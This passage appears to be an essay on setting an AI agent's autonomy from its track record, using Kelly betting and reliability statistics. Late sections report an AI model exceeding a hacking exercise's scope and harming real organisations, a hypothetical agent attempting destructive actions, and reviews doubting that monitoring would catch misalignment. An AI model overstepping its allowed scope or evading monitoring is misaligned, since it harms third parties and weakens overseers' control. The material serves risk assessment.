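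When an assessor already has some confidence in a system, the prior can limit how much further evidence adds. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a driverless car that moves to a new setting, where its assessor starts with 80% confidence in its safety. With 200 clean runs in the new setting, adding 1,000 clean runs from the old one raises that confidence only from 84.4% to 89.9%. More clean runs from the old setting can raise it only up to a limit that depends on the assessor's starting assumptions.

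*Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) compares raw success rates with posterior confidence for software that had learned to land a craft. Near the approval threshold, the raw rates made the controllers look more ready for use than the small number of trials could justify.

### Failure rates too low to test

The same arithmetic applies to aircraft, whose critical systems are supposed to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much failure-free running would show that software meets such a target. They found that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a chance of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further time t without failing. The program must therefore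 run for a billion hours without failing before the observer can give it an even chance of running for a billion more. The uniform prior gives nearly the same rule for an AI agent. After 200 clean runs, the chance that the next 200 will also be clean is 201/401.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the testing time for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single failure would take about 1.1 million years to appear with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and it would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

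Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much either. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military command system whose estimated time between failures rose about 3.6-fold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the repair records of six programs to the reliability that aviation requires. Even if the trends continued perfectly, finding the last necessary fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

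A strong prior could make up for a limited track record, but the prior must also be supported by evidence. Suppose a developer argues that its methods have always produced safe software. Littlewood and Strigini show that after n successes in n attempts, an observer who initially knew nothing about the success rate should put the probability of success on the next attempt at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe products, the chance that the eleventh is unsafe is still one in twelve, even assuming that it resembles the others.

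Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that acts rarely but can be tested quickly. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. This does not help with their flight-control systems, which handle ten inputs a second. Some AI agents are closer to the exception, because an organisation can run thousands of simulated tasks in parallel. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and agreed that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether engineers can trust the simulation and the program that marks the answers. They also wrote that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence its owners have the resources to collect, although many people believed the pair had set a fixed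 number.

### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars provide the largest track record of any AI system that operates in public with lives at stake. Kalra and Paddock estimated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that demonstrating their reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, which the fleets of the time would need tens or hundreds of years to drive. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that a driverless car does no worse, its developer needs 275 million miles without a death.

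Waymo's cars had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles at the time of *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). By September 2026 they had driven 271 million without a human driver (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that they now add 50 million each quarter, so the distance that looked impossible in 2016 is now feasible.

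How much a track record proves depends on the kind of failure. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports Waymo's calculation that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, an 82% reduction. These figures imply roughly 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. With 185 events, the random error in the crash rate is only about 7%, so the main uncertainty is whether the comparison with human drivers is fair. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study that also found a large gap, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers.

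Deaths are much rarer. Average human drivers would cause about three over 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would only just support the claim that the cars are no worse. A single death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Showing that the cars are ten times safer than people would take 2.75 billion miles without a death, or about twelve more years at the current rate.

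A large total can also hide poor reliability in one kind of work. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones, California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways and the company paused freeway rides across the country. Millions of safe miles on city streets are poor evidence of how safely the cars drive through construction zones on a freeway. An organisation that counts an AI agent's clean runs has to keep a separate count for each kind of work that can go wrong in different ways.

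### Letting safe operation justify the next step

Even if nobody can prove in advance that a system will be safe for its lifetime, a developer can still seek confidence in a shorter period of operation. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much further a system may run before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit, an amount it calls the confidence horizon. Each time the system reaches its horizon safely, the longer record supports a longer horizon.

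The calculation starts from P, the prior probability that the system contains no dangerous fault at all, so that its failure rate is exactly zero. The assessor does not have to specify any other beliefs, because the method assumes the worst about them. Suppose a faulty system would have had a chance x of surviving the record so far. Its chance of surviving a further period r times as long as well is x^(1 + r). Given the clean record, the probability of a clean future is then

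[P + (1 − P)x^(1 + r)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

The method uses the value of x that makes this smallest. If P is 90% and the future period is five times as long as the past one, the result is 94%. The worst case is a system with a 69% chance of surviving the past period and a 16% chance of surviving the future one, because a much worse system would probably have failed already and a much better one would be less dangerous.

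Only the ratio of future to past operation matters, so for a given confidence level and starting P, the permitted future operation is a fixed multiple of what the system has already completed without failure. For an assessor who wants 95% confidence, the multiple is five if P starts at 92%, one if it starts at 82%, and a fifth if it starts at 50%.

Those multiples refer to total operation, which a growing fleet accumulates faster. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, a multiple of five covers only about 1.45 times the past in calendar time. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for two years before production begins at ten a month, and the horizon drops to ten months. Starting production at three a month and raising it to ten a month after a year keeps the horizon above fifteen months. The same applies to an organisation that suddenly runs many more copies of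 an agent. A record that would have covered one copy for a year might cover fifty copies for a week.

Bootstrapping and Kelly staking both allow more exposure after a clean record. Bootstrapping limits the chance of any mishap before the next review, without accounting for what the system earns or the size of the loss from a mishap. Kelly staking assumes that failures will happen and limits the share of the bankroll lost in each. Suppose an organisation applies both to the running example after 200 clean runs, with the uniform prior. The Kelly formula exposes half the bankroll on the next task. The 95% rule allows about ten more tasks, regardless of the stake, because the chance of m further clean runs is 201/(201 + m).

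After a failure, the Kelly stake falls, possibly to zero, and recovers as the count improves, whereas in the bootstrapping model one mishap proves the failure rate is not zero and destroys all confidence at once. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable for a heavy truck in a mine, which has a simple job in a controlled place and should never have an accident. It does not suit a large fleet on public roads, where crashes will eventually happen even if the cars are acceptably safe. A substantial chance of having no faults is also implausible for such a complex system. Bishop and colleagues suggest instead using the probability that the failure rate is below some very small bound, but developers would then have to keep tightening the bound with other evidence.

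AI agents mostly resemble the cars on public roads. The method is still useful for an agent with a narrow task behind simple, well-checked barriers, since P can then describe the barriers rather than the model. Frequent updates also make the method harder to apply, because a track record carries over to a new version only if there is good reason to think that version is no worse.

### Testing by betting

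A tester can also use the Kelly criterion to weigh the evidence about an agent's reliability. To test whether the agent is too unreliable to deploy, the tester starts with one unit of play money and bets that each run will succeed, at odds that would be fair if the agent were that unreliable. If it is, no betting strategy has a positive expected profit, and the chance of the money growing to 20 units is at most one in twenty. Reaching 20 units is therefore evidence that the agent is more reliable than that.

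*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) gives the general theory of e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most one if the hypothesis under test is true. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes it as the payoff from a bet that costs one unit. The tester's winnings therefore directly measure the evidence against the hypothesis.

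For the running example, the natural hypothesis to test is that the failure rate is at least 1/101, where the edge disappears. At that rate, the fair odds on a success are 0.01, the same as the agent's real odds. The test is therefore the same bet as the deployment, made with play money, and the tester also has to choose how much to stake.

A tester who bets everything every time multiplies the money by 1.01 with each success and reaches 20 units after 302 clean runs. The 95% bound gives the same number because both depend on when (100/101)ⁿ falls below 0.05. But one failure leaves this tester with nothing. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of completing 302 clean runs, so the tester would usually fail to recognise a good agent.

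The Kelly stake does better. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (2026) gives it as

(θ₁ − θ₀)/(1 − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the success rate under the hypothesis and θ₁ is the rate the tester expects. With θ₀ = 100/101 and θ₁ = 99.5%, it is 49.5%, exactly the stake that the original formula gives for this agent. Each success now adds about 0.5% to the money and each failure roughly halves it. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, the tester reaches 20 units after about 2,000 runs on average. A tester who stakes 25% needs about 2,900, and one who stakes 90% usually loses almost everything. Kelly's theorem about growth therefore becomes a statement about evidence: no other fixed stake accumulates it faster in the long run. The advantage depends on a good guess for θ₁, though a tester can revise the guess as results come in.

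The betting test also lets the tester check the results after every run and stop at any time, because its one-in-twenty guarantee covers the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units. This is useful because an organisation that reviews an agent after every task is tempted to stop the test as soon as the results look good. With the p-values used in most statistics, checking repeatedly in this way raises the chance of a false positive above the stated level.

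Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, apply a related idea to robots, which are expensive to test in the real world. Before each physical trial, their method uses simulations to bet on whether the result will be above or below the running estimate, then gives more weight to trials with larger bets. They prove that Kelly bets come close to the weights that give the most accurate estimate of the robot's performance. The bets involve no real money, so they can be as small as the mathematics requires.

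### Evidence without a stake

Under the Kelly formula, an organisation that begins with the uniform prior stakes nothing on a new agent. If its only evidence came from live work, it would never gather any, and the stake would stay at zero. Tests with play money could provide evidence without requiring a real stake.

An agent with no record can build one through shadow running. It receives real tasks and produces answers, but people or an existing system still do the actual work, and someone scores the agent's answers afterwards. Even when the agent fails, the only costs are computing and scoring. In the running example, 200 shadow runs would take an agent from no record to a stake of 50% without exposing any of the bankroll. The agent can also shadow many workers at once, so the organisation can often collect the record faster than in live use.

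The estimate is only as accurate as the scoring. If reviewers miss half of the serious failures, the true failure rate is twice the recorded one. After 200 apparently clean runs, correcting for this raises the estimate from 1/202 to 2/202 and lowers the correct stake from 50% to zero. Reviewers could realistically miss half, because the failures that matter most may have subtle causes and take weeks to do any damage.

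Long tasks are harder to shadow than single decisions. An organisation can compare an agent's verdict on a loan with a banker's, but an agent that repairs software has to see the result of its first command before it chooses the second. The organisation then needs a copy of the system for the agent to act on, so the shadow run becomes a simulation. The agent may also behave differently when its work has no consequences. Shadow runs are therefore stronger evidence for tasks with short, checkable answers than for the open-ended work in which autonomy is most valuable.

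### How reliable current agents are

Most published measurements of AI agents report the share of tasks they complete. This differs from the success rate in the Kelly formula because an agent that gives up on a task fails it without losing the stake. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured several other properties that matter more here in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 of the tasks in GAIA, a collection of general problems that require web browsing and work with files. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which agents can issue refunds and change bookings. Earlier researchers had checked those 26 tasks for errors.

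They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, introduced technical faults and asked the agents how confident they were. From the results they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task give the same outcome, by similar steps and at similar cost |
| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or the user rephrases the request |
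| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm this does |

Over two years of model releases, the overall reliability score improved only slightly, while the share of tasks completed rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a problem often failed to solve it again, and many handled a broken tool better than a reworded request. The newest models in the study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but the study does not cover later ones such as Claude Opus 5.5.

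An organisation gains more from an agent whose failures are predictable. Suppose an agent in the running example has a failure rate of 0.1% on nine tenths of its tasks and 8.1% on the rest, which averages 0.9%. An organisation that cannot tell the tasks apart stakes 9.1% on each and grows by about 0.004% per task. If the agent can identify the risky tenth, the organisation can refuse those tasks and stake 89.9% on the others, and growth rises to about 0.6% per task, more than a hundred times as fast. Rabanser and colleagues call this ability discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to the tasks that will succeed. They found that discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones. Average confidence had become more accurate on both benchmarks, but an accurate average does not show which tasks to refuse.

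Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. They leave safety out because serious violations are rare and extreme, so an average would hide them. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a high average score. They recommend treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint instead.

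Even their separate safety score has this problem. The score is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a major one has a severity of 1. An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks and an agent with major violations in 1% both score 0.99. If only major violations lose the stake, the Kelly formula would give the first agent nearly the whole bankroll and the second nothing.

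The most capable models had the fewest violations, and most violations were minor. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. But another AI model judged what counted as a violation, and neither set of tasks is large enough to establish a low failure rate. Even if none of the 165 GAIA tasks had a serious violation, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious violations would be 1.8%, almost twice the failure rate at which the stake in the running example falls to zero. For the 26 airline tasks, the bound would be about 11%, and running each task five times would lower it only to the extent that repeated attempts at the same task could fail independently.

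## Betting less than the formula says

Few people who use the Kelly formula stake the full amount it recommends. In Thorp's experience, most cautious gamblers and investors find that full Kelly loses large parts of their money uncomfortably often, so they bet a fixed share of f* instead. Half is a popular choice among gamblers (Metel, 2017, *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*). An organisation could do the same with an AI agent and expose only half of what the agent's track record seems to justify. Whether it should depends on what the smaller stake gives up and which mistakes it guards against.

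### The price of a smaller stake

Full Kelly for a small bet is about μ/σ², where μ and σ² are again the average and variance of the return per unit staked. If a gambler stakes a share c of that amount, the growth rate is about

(μ²/σ²)(c − c²/2)

At full Kelly, c is 1 and the growth rate is half of μ²/σ². Betting a fraction c of the Kelly stake therefore gives c(2 − c) of the maximum growth rate, which is 75% at half Kelly.

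Betting less reduces risk much faster than it reduces growth. Thorp treats the logarithm of the bankroll as a random walk with upward drift g and variance v per bet. The chance that the bankroll ever falls to a fraction x of its starting value is then about x^(2g/v). At a stake of cf*, v is c²μ²/σ², and the exponent simplifies to 2/c − 1.

| Share of full Kelly staked | Share of maximum growth | Chance of ever halving | Chance of doubling before halving |
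|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 44% | 0.8% | 99% |
| A half | 75% | 12.5% | 89% |
| Full | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| One and a half times | 75% | 79% | 56% |
| Twice | 0 | 100% | 50% |

A gambler who stakes one and a half times the Kelly amount gets the same growth as one who stakes half of it, but is six times as likely to see the bankroll halve. Ziemba and MacLean (2011), in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, conclude that nobody should ever bet more than full Kelly, because doing so reduces both growth and security. Below full Kelly, betting less increases security but reduces growth.

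The approximations are less accurate for lopsided bets such as the running example. At a failure rate of 0.5%, half Kelly keeps 69% of the maximum growth instead of 75%, and growth reaches zero at 1.6 times the Kelly stake instead of twice. The chance that the bankroll ever halves is about 39% at full Kelly and 6% at half Kelly, lower than in the table, because the agent usually builds up a surplus before its first failure. At full Kelly, though, that failure still takes 49.5% of the bankroll at that point.

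Ziemba and MacLean also simulated 3,000 forty-year histories of an investor who divided money between American shares and Treasury bills once a year. Full Kelly meant borrowing to hold shares worth 153% of the investor's wealth. At about half Kelly, the unluckiest investor finished with 70% of the starting sum. At 5% above full Kelly, the average final fortune was six times as large, but the unluckiest investor owed 133 times the starting sum, and 70% of investors multiplied their money tenfold, compared with 76% at half Kelly.

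### Does a fraction protect against error?

Thorp's other argument for staking less is that the true edge is usually smaller than the estimated one. An investor may have found a pattern that existed only in past data, and a method that works attracts competitors. Even in blackjack, where a player can calculate the odds, tiredness and mistakes reduce the edge. If the true edge is half the estimate, full Kelly is about twice the right stake and produces no growth, while half Kelly is about right.

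In the running example, suppose an organisation believes its agent fails in 0.5% of tasks. The table gives the growth rate per task if the true failure rate is different.

| True failure rate | Full Kelly (49.5% exposed) | Half Kelly (24.8%) | Quarter Kelly (12.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.356% | 0.190% | 0.097% |
| 0.5% | 0.150% | 0.104% | 0.057% |
| 0.8% | −0.057% | 0.018% | 0.017% |
| 0.9% | −0.126% | −0.011% | 0.004% |

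At a true rate of 0.8%, full Kelly halves the bankroll in about 1,200 tasks, while half Kelly doubles it in about 3,900. Half Kelly earns 90% of the growth the organisation could have had if it had known the true rate. At 0.9%, however, half Kelly also loses money.

This case for fractions considers errors in only one direction. Suppose the organisation thinks rates of 0.2% and 0.8% are equally likely, which gives an average of 0.5%. Full Kelly then has an average growth rate of 0.150% and half Kelly 0.104%, the same as if the agent's rate were certain to be 0.5%. Half Kelly gains some growth if the agent turns out to be worse than expected, but it gives up more if the agent turns out to be better.

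The same holds for any spread of beliefs, so a Kelly bettor can use the posterior mean. Browne and Whitt proved the corresponding result for a bettor who keeps learning in *Portfolio Choice and the Bayesian Kelly Criterion* (1996). If the bettor has logarithmic utility and a correct posterior, uncertainty about the failure rate doesn't justify cutting the bet any further.

### Raw estimates

*Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* (Baker and McHale, 2013) seems to contradict this. It shows that a bettor who is unsure of the probability of winning should shrink the stake, and the shrunken stakes did better than ordinary Kelly stakes both in simulations and on tennis betting data. A commenter on *Never Go Full Kelly*, the forum post that popularised this result, asked why a person with logarithmic utility and a best estimate of the probability should do anything except stake the full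 Kelly amount for that estimate. The poster replied that the commenter was averaging over the values that the true probability might take, given the estimate, while the post averages over the estimates that a bettor might arrive at.

The second kind of averaging does call for a cut. Suppose a bettor's estimated stakes are right on average but scatter around f* with a variance of V. The cost of volatility depends on the square of the stake, and the average square is f*² + V. If the bettor always stakes a share c of the estimate, the average growth rate is about

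cf*μ − ½c²σ²(f*² + V)

which is highest at c = f*²/(f*² + V). When the typical error is as large as the right stake itself, the best share is one half.

*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) gives the best fraction of the full Kelly bet as s²/(s² + τ²), where s² is the strength of the real signal and τ² is the noise in the estimate. A Bayesian would shrink the raw estimate towards the prior by the same factor. The two positions therefore agree, because fractional Kelly on the raw estimate is the same bet as full Kelly on the shrunken one. A bettor who both shrinks the estimate and bets fractional Kelly has allowed for the same error twice.

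After 200 clean runs in the running example, half Kelly using the raw failure rate of zero and full Kelly using the posterior mean with a uniform prior both expose 50% of the bankroll. If the organisation also halves the posterior-mean stake to allow for estimation error, it exposes only 25% for no good reason.

No single fraction is right for all raw estimates, either. Chu, Wu and Swartz studied sports bettors' tendency to overestimate their chances. They obtained smaller stakes than ordinary Kelly in every case they examined, but the size of the cut varied greatly with how they chose to measure the loss from an error. Robust optimisation, which plans for unfavourable errors within a set range, had the best returns in Metel's horse-racing study and also bet much less than ordinary Kelly.

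### Selection and wrong models

A posterior is correct only if the prior and the model behind it are, and organisations have a particular reason to doubt theirs because they usually deploy the agent that did best in testing. Suppose an organisation tries twenty agents on 200 tasks each, and all of them have a true failure rate of 0.9%. There is a 97% chance that at least one agent will have no failures. If the organisation applies the uniform prior to that agent alone, it exposes 50% of the bankroll when it should expose 9.1%, and the bankroll shrinks by 0.13% per task. The bankroll still shrinks with half Kelly, but grows slightly with quarter Kelly.

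Using the discarded results is a better remedy than cutting the stake, which is a cruder correction and useful mainly when nobody kept those results. The twenty agents would have failed about 36 times in 4,000 runs, or 0.9%. A prior based on all of them would have shown that the clean record was probably luck.

In betting markets, other people's opinions can serve as the prior. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) shows that staking a share c of full Kelly is the same as staking full Kelly on a weighted average of two probabilities, with weight c on the bettor's own and the rest on the market's. Half Kelly therefore suits someone who thinks the market knows as much as they do. The same algebra applies to an AI agent. In the running example, half Kelly amounts to believing that the failure rate is halfway between the estimate of 0.5% and the break-even rate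 of 0.99%. But the justification for averaging doesn't carry over, because a market's break-even probability is a price that reflects what other people know, while the agent's break-even rate depends only on what it earns and what it could destroy, and so is no evidence of how often it fails. An insurer's price for covering the same failure would be more informative to average with.

A wrong model can do more damage than a noisy estimate. The model may be wrong because tasks become harder or because a failure can lose more than the stake. If the true edge is zero or negative, every positive stake loses money, and betting a fraction of the Kelly stake only slows the loss. Ziemba and MacLean report that errors in the estimated average return cost an investor with logarithmic utility about 100 times as much as errors in the estimated correlations between assets. For an agent with rare, large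 failures, the average return depends heavily on the failure rate.

The formula also gives its largest stakes when losses seem very unlikely, which is when a small misjudgement of the probability is hardest to detect. Ziemba lists these very large bets among the rule's bad properties. He and MacLean give the example of the investor Mohnish Pabrai, who considered an investment with an 80% chance of at least doubling within two years, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of his wealth, but Pabrai invested 10%. Ziemba and MacLean call this rather low, but they think possible miscalculations, unforeseen disasters and his other opportunities justified staking far less than the formula gave.

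*Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative* (Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner, 2017) argues for the opposite correction. It compares the Kelly stake calculated from an assumed probability distribution with the stake calculated from a sample of outcomes. In some cases the theoretical stake is zero even though the sample reveals "golden" opportunities. This argument is dangerous when applied to an AI agent, because a few hundred runs can easily miss the rare failure that made the theoretical stake so small. But it does show that a very pessimistic model can lead to missing worthwhile bets.

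### Aversion to risk

One reason for a cut remains even if the estimate is perfect: the bettor may dislike losses more than logarithmic utility implies. Suppose utility is w^α/α, where w is wealth and α is less than zero. Ziemba and MacLean give the matching share of full Kelly as

c = 1/(1 − α)

The formula is exact when returns follow a lognormal distribution, a common model of share prices, and approximate otherwise. Half Kelly corresponds to α = −1, which gives the utility function of Samuelson's cautious investor Harriet, and quarter Kelly corresponds to α = −3. In the running example at a failure rate of 0.5%, Harriet's exact stake is 29% of the bankroll, a little above half Kelly. Ziemba estimates that the economist John Maynard Keynes, who managed the endowment of King's College, Cambridge, bet about 80% of full Kelly.

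These utility functions imply strong preferences. With logarithmic utility, losing half the bankroll is as bad as doubling it is good. With Harriet's utility function, losing half is worse than any possible gain is good, so she would refuse an even chance of halving her money or multiplying it a millionfold. At α = −3, the same is true of losing 21%. An organisation that adopts quarter Kelly because it sounds prudent may not be nearly so averse to losses, in which case it needs another reason to bet less than the formula says.

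### Setting a limit on losses

Most organisations would find it easier to state the loss they want to avoid than to choose a utility function. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, turn such a statement into a stake. The bettor chooses a floor α, as a fraction of the starting bankroll, and the highest acceptable chance β of ever falling below it. (This α has nothing to do with the one in the utility function.) The method then maximises growth subject to

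E[R^(−λ)] ≤ 1, where λ = log β / log α

Here R is the factor by which one bet multiplies the bankroll, and E means the average over its possible outcomes. Under this condition, the bankroll raised to the power −λ does not increase on average. This quantity starts at 1 and would exceed 1/β if the bankroll fell below the floor. A nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 and does not increase on average has at most a β chance of ever exceeding 1/β. The same reasoning limits an unreliable agent's chance of turning one unit of play money into twenty.

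A 10% limit on the chance of ever losing more than 30% gives λ = 6.46. The condition also limits the chance of falling to any other level, so the chance of ever losing half is at most about 1.1%. Full Kelly satisfies the condition with λ = 1, so the chance of ever falling below a fraction x of the starting bankroll is at most x, even for lopsided bets.

Busseti and colleagues tested the method on a problem with 19 risky bets and 100 possible outcomes. They ran 10,000 simulations of each strategy, each lasting 100 rounds of betting.

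| Strategy | Growth rate per round | Chance of losing more than 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 6.2% | 39.7% |
| Constrained, with λ = 6.46 | 4.3% | 7.3% |
| Constrained, with λ = 5.5 | 4.7% | 9.9% |
| Fractional Kelly with about the same risk | about 3.5% | 10% |

The constrained bets beat fractional Kelly because they change how the money is divided among the 19 bets, while fractional Kelly only scales the whole portfolio down. But in a second test, with returns that resembled those of shares, Busseti and colleagues found essentially no difference between the two. For a single bet with two outcomes, the constrained solution is always a fraction of full Kelly, and the method determines which fraction to use.

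In the running example at a failure rate of 0.5%, the same 10% limit gives a stake of 15.6% of the bankroll, just under a third of full Kelly. This stake keeps 47% of the maximum growth, and the actual chance of ever losing more than 30% is about 7%. But the guarantee holds only if the organisation knows the failure rate. If the true rate is 0.8%, the chance of ever losing more than 30% rises to over half, although the same stake still produces growth. An organisation that wants the limit to hold has to calculate the stake from a cautious estimate of the failure rate.

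### Choosing a fraction for an AI agent

Someone granting autonomy should therefore decide why they want a cut before they choose its size, because the reason determines whether the cut should shrink over time. A cut for estimation error should shrink as the track record grows. Using the 95% upper bound on the failure rate already has this effect, because the stake it allows approaches the stake from the posterior mean as clean runs accumulate. A cut for risk aversion should remain however long the record is. If an organisation adopts half Kelly without giving a reason, nobody can later tell whether 10,000 clean runs justify giving the agent more autonomy.

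Caution about the estimate should also be applied in one place, where others can see it. When Thorp tested a sports betting system in 1994, he deliberately used conservative estimates of its edge and let the Kelly method set the bets. Over 101 days, he made a profit of $123,000 on a bankroll of $50,000, compared with an expected $89,000 or so. The difference was partly luck, but Thorp thought the low estimates also explained some of it. If engineers lower their estimate of an agent's reliability, a risk team takes the 95% bound, and then a manager halves the result, the final stake may be far below what any of them intended.

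The main drawback of betting less is slower growth. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the agent in the running example needs about 460 tasks to double the bankroll at full Kelly, 670 at half and 1,200 at a quarter. Many organisations would accept that delay to avoid losing half their bankroll in one failure. They may also be less patient than the theory assumes. Thorp observes that bettors in a large downswing generally quit or no longer have enough for the minimum bet. An organisation that would withdraw all its agents after losing 30% will never get the long-run growth of full Kelly, so it should take that reaction into account when setting its limit.

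When permissions come in large steps, the choice of fraction can determine whether the agent gets any new scope. Suppose access to a live database would expose 40% of the bankroll. At a failure rate of 0.5%, an organisation using full Kelly would grant the access, but one that treats half Kelly as a ceiling would refuse until backups or narrower access limited the possible loss to about 25%. If a failure could destroy more than the whole bankroll, nominally staking a smaller fraction would not make the access safe.

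## When good behaviour at small stakes does not predict behaviour at large ones

A coin that lands heads 60% of the time does so whether the gambler bets a dollar or a fortune. The Kelly formula relies on this, because the gambler uses the results of past bets to choose the size of the next one. An AI system's failure rate can change between its past work and its next task. The developer may replace the model, wider scope may bring harder tasks, or the system may behave differently when more is at stake. A longer record of the same kind of work reduces sampling error but does not protect against these changes.

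### New versions with old records

If an organisation upgrades an agent and leaves its scope alone, it judges the new version by the old version's record. Suppose an agent in the running example has 1,000 clean runs, enough for a stake of 90%. The organisation installs a new version and thinks there is a 95% chance that it is as reliable as the old one, and a 5% chance that the upgrade introduced a fault that makes it fail one task in five. The average failure rate is then 1.1%, and the right stake drops to zero.

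If the new version completed ten test runs without failing, the stake would return to 79%, because a version with that fault would probably have failed by then. Short retests catch frequent faults this way, but they do little to catch rare faults or faults that appear only in work the tests leave out.

Anthropic's pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 (2025) dealt with this problem model by model. It left out most of the evidence from the model's use after release so that the same argument could apply to later models with similar capabilities and risks. Claude Opus 4.1 met the conditions for reusing the argument, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still counts experience with earlier models as one reason to think that new ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, where a model acts on aims or reasoning that a well-informed person would find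 clearly objectionable. The company lists as a limitation that capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow.

### Tasks and harms missing from the record

An agent with more options also meets different problems from the ones its user would have faced, such as high-stakes automated negotiations, as Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They prove that a user should be willing to delegate every possible problem only if the agent's values almost perfectly match the user's own. For one kind of work, a moderately misaligned agent can still be worth using if it is accurate enough or can reach better opportunities. A track record can support trusting an agent with a particular kind of work, but not with every possible problem.

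For example, an agent that fails in 0.1% of its present tasks gets a stake of 90%. If its scope widens so that one task in ten is of a new kind, and it fails in 5% of those, its average failure rate rises to 0.59% and the stake falls to 40%.

Some harms are missing from the record because the agent could not cause them. Suppose an agent attempts something destructive in 10% of its tasks but is so inept that only one attempt in a hundred succeeds. It loses the stake in 0.1% of tasks, so the formula again gives 90%. A successor with the same inclinations that succeeded half the time would lose the stake in 5% of tasks, and the formula would give it no stake. An organisation could predict this only if it counted attempts as well as losses.

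METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a similar weakness in Anthropic's case for the safety of its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

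If a model has a clean record because its abilities were limited, that record is poor evidence of how more capable models will behave. Those limits may also be disappearing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, considered the danger that AI systems will take over AI research. It too rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

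The same model can behave differently under different conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns hacking exercises that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set for Claude Mythos 5. The testers deliberately left internet access on and ran the model without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its general releases. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

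By contrast, when Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which its models might have reached the internet, it found only three incidents. This count is not directly comparable to the rate of one run in five, because the three incidents were actual break-ins and most models in the larger set may never have tried to go online. But nobody who knew only the larger set would have predicted that rate.

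### A system that waits

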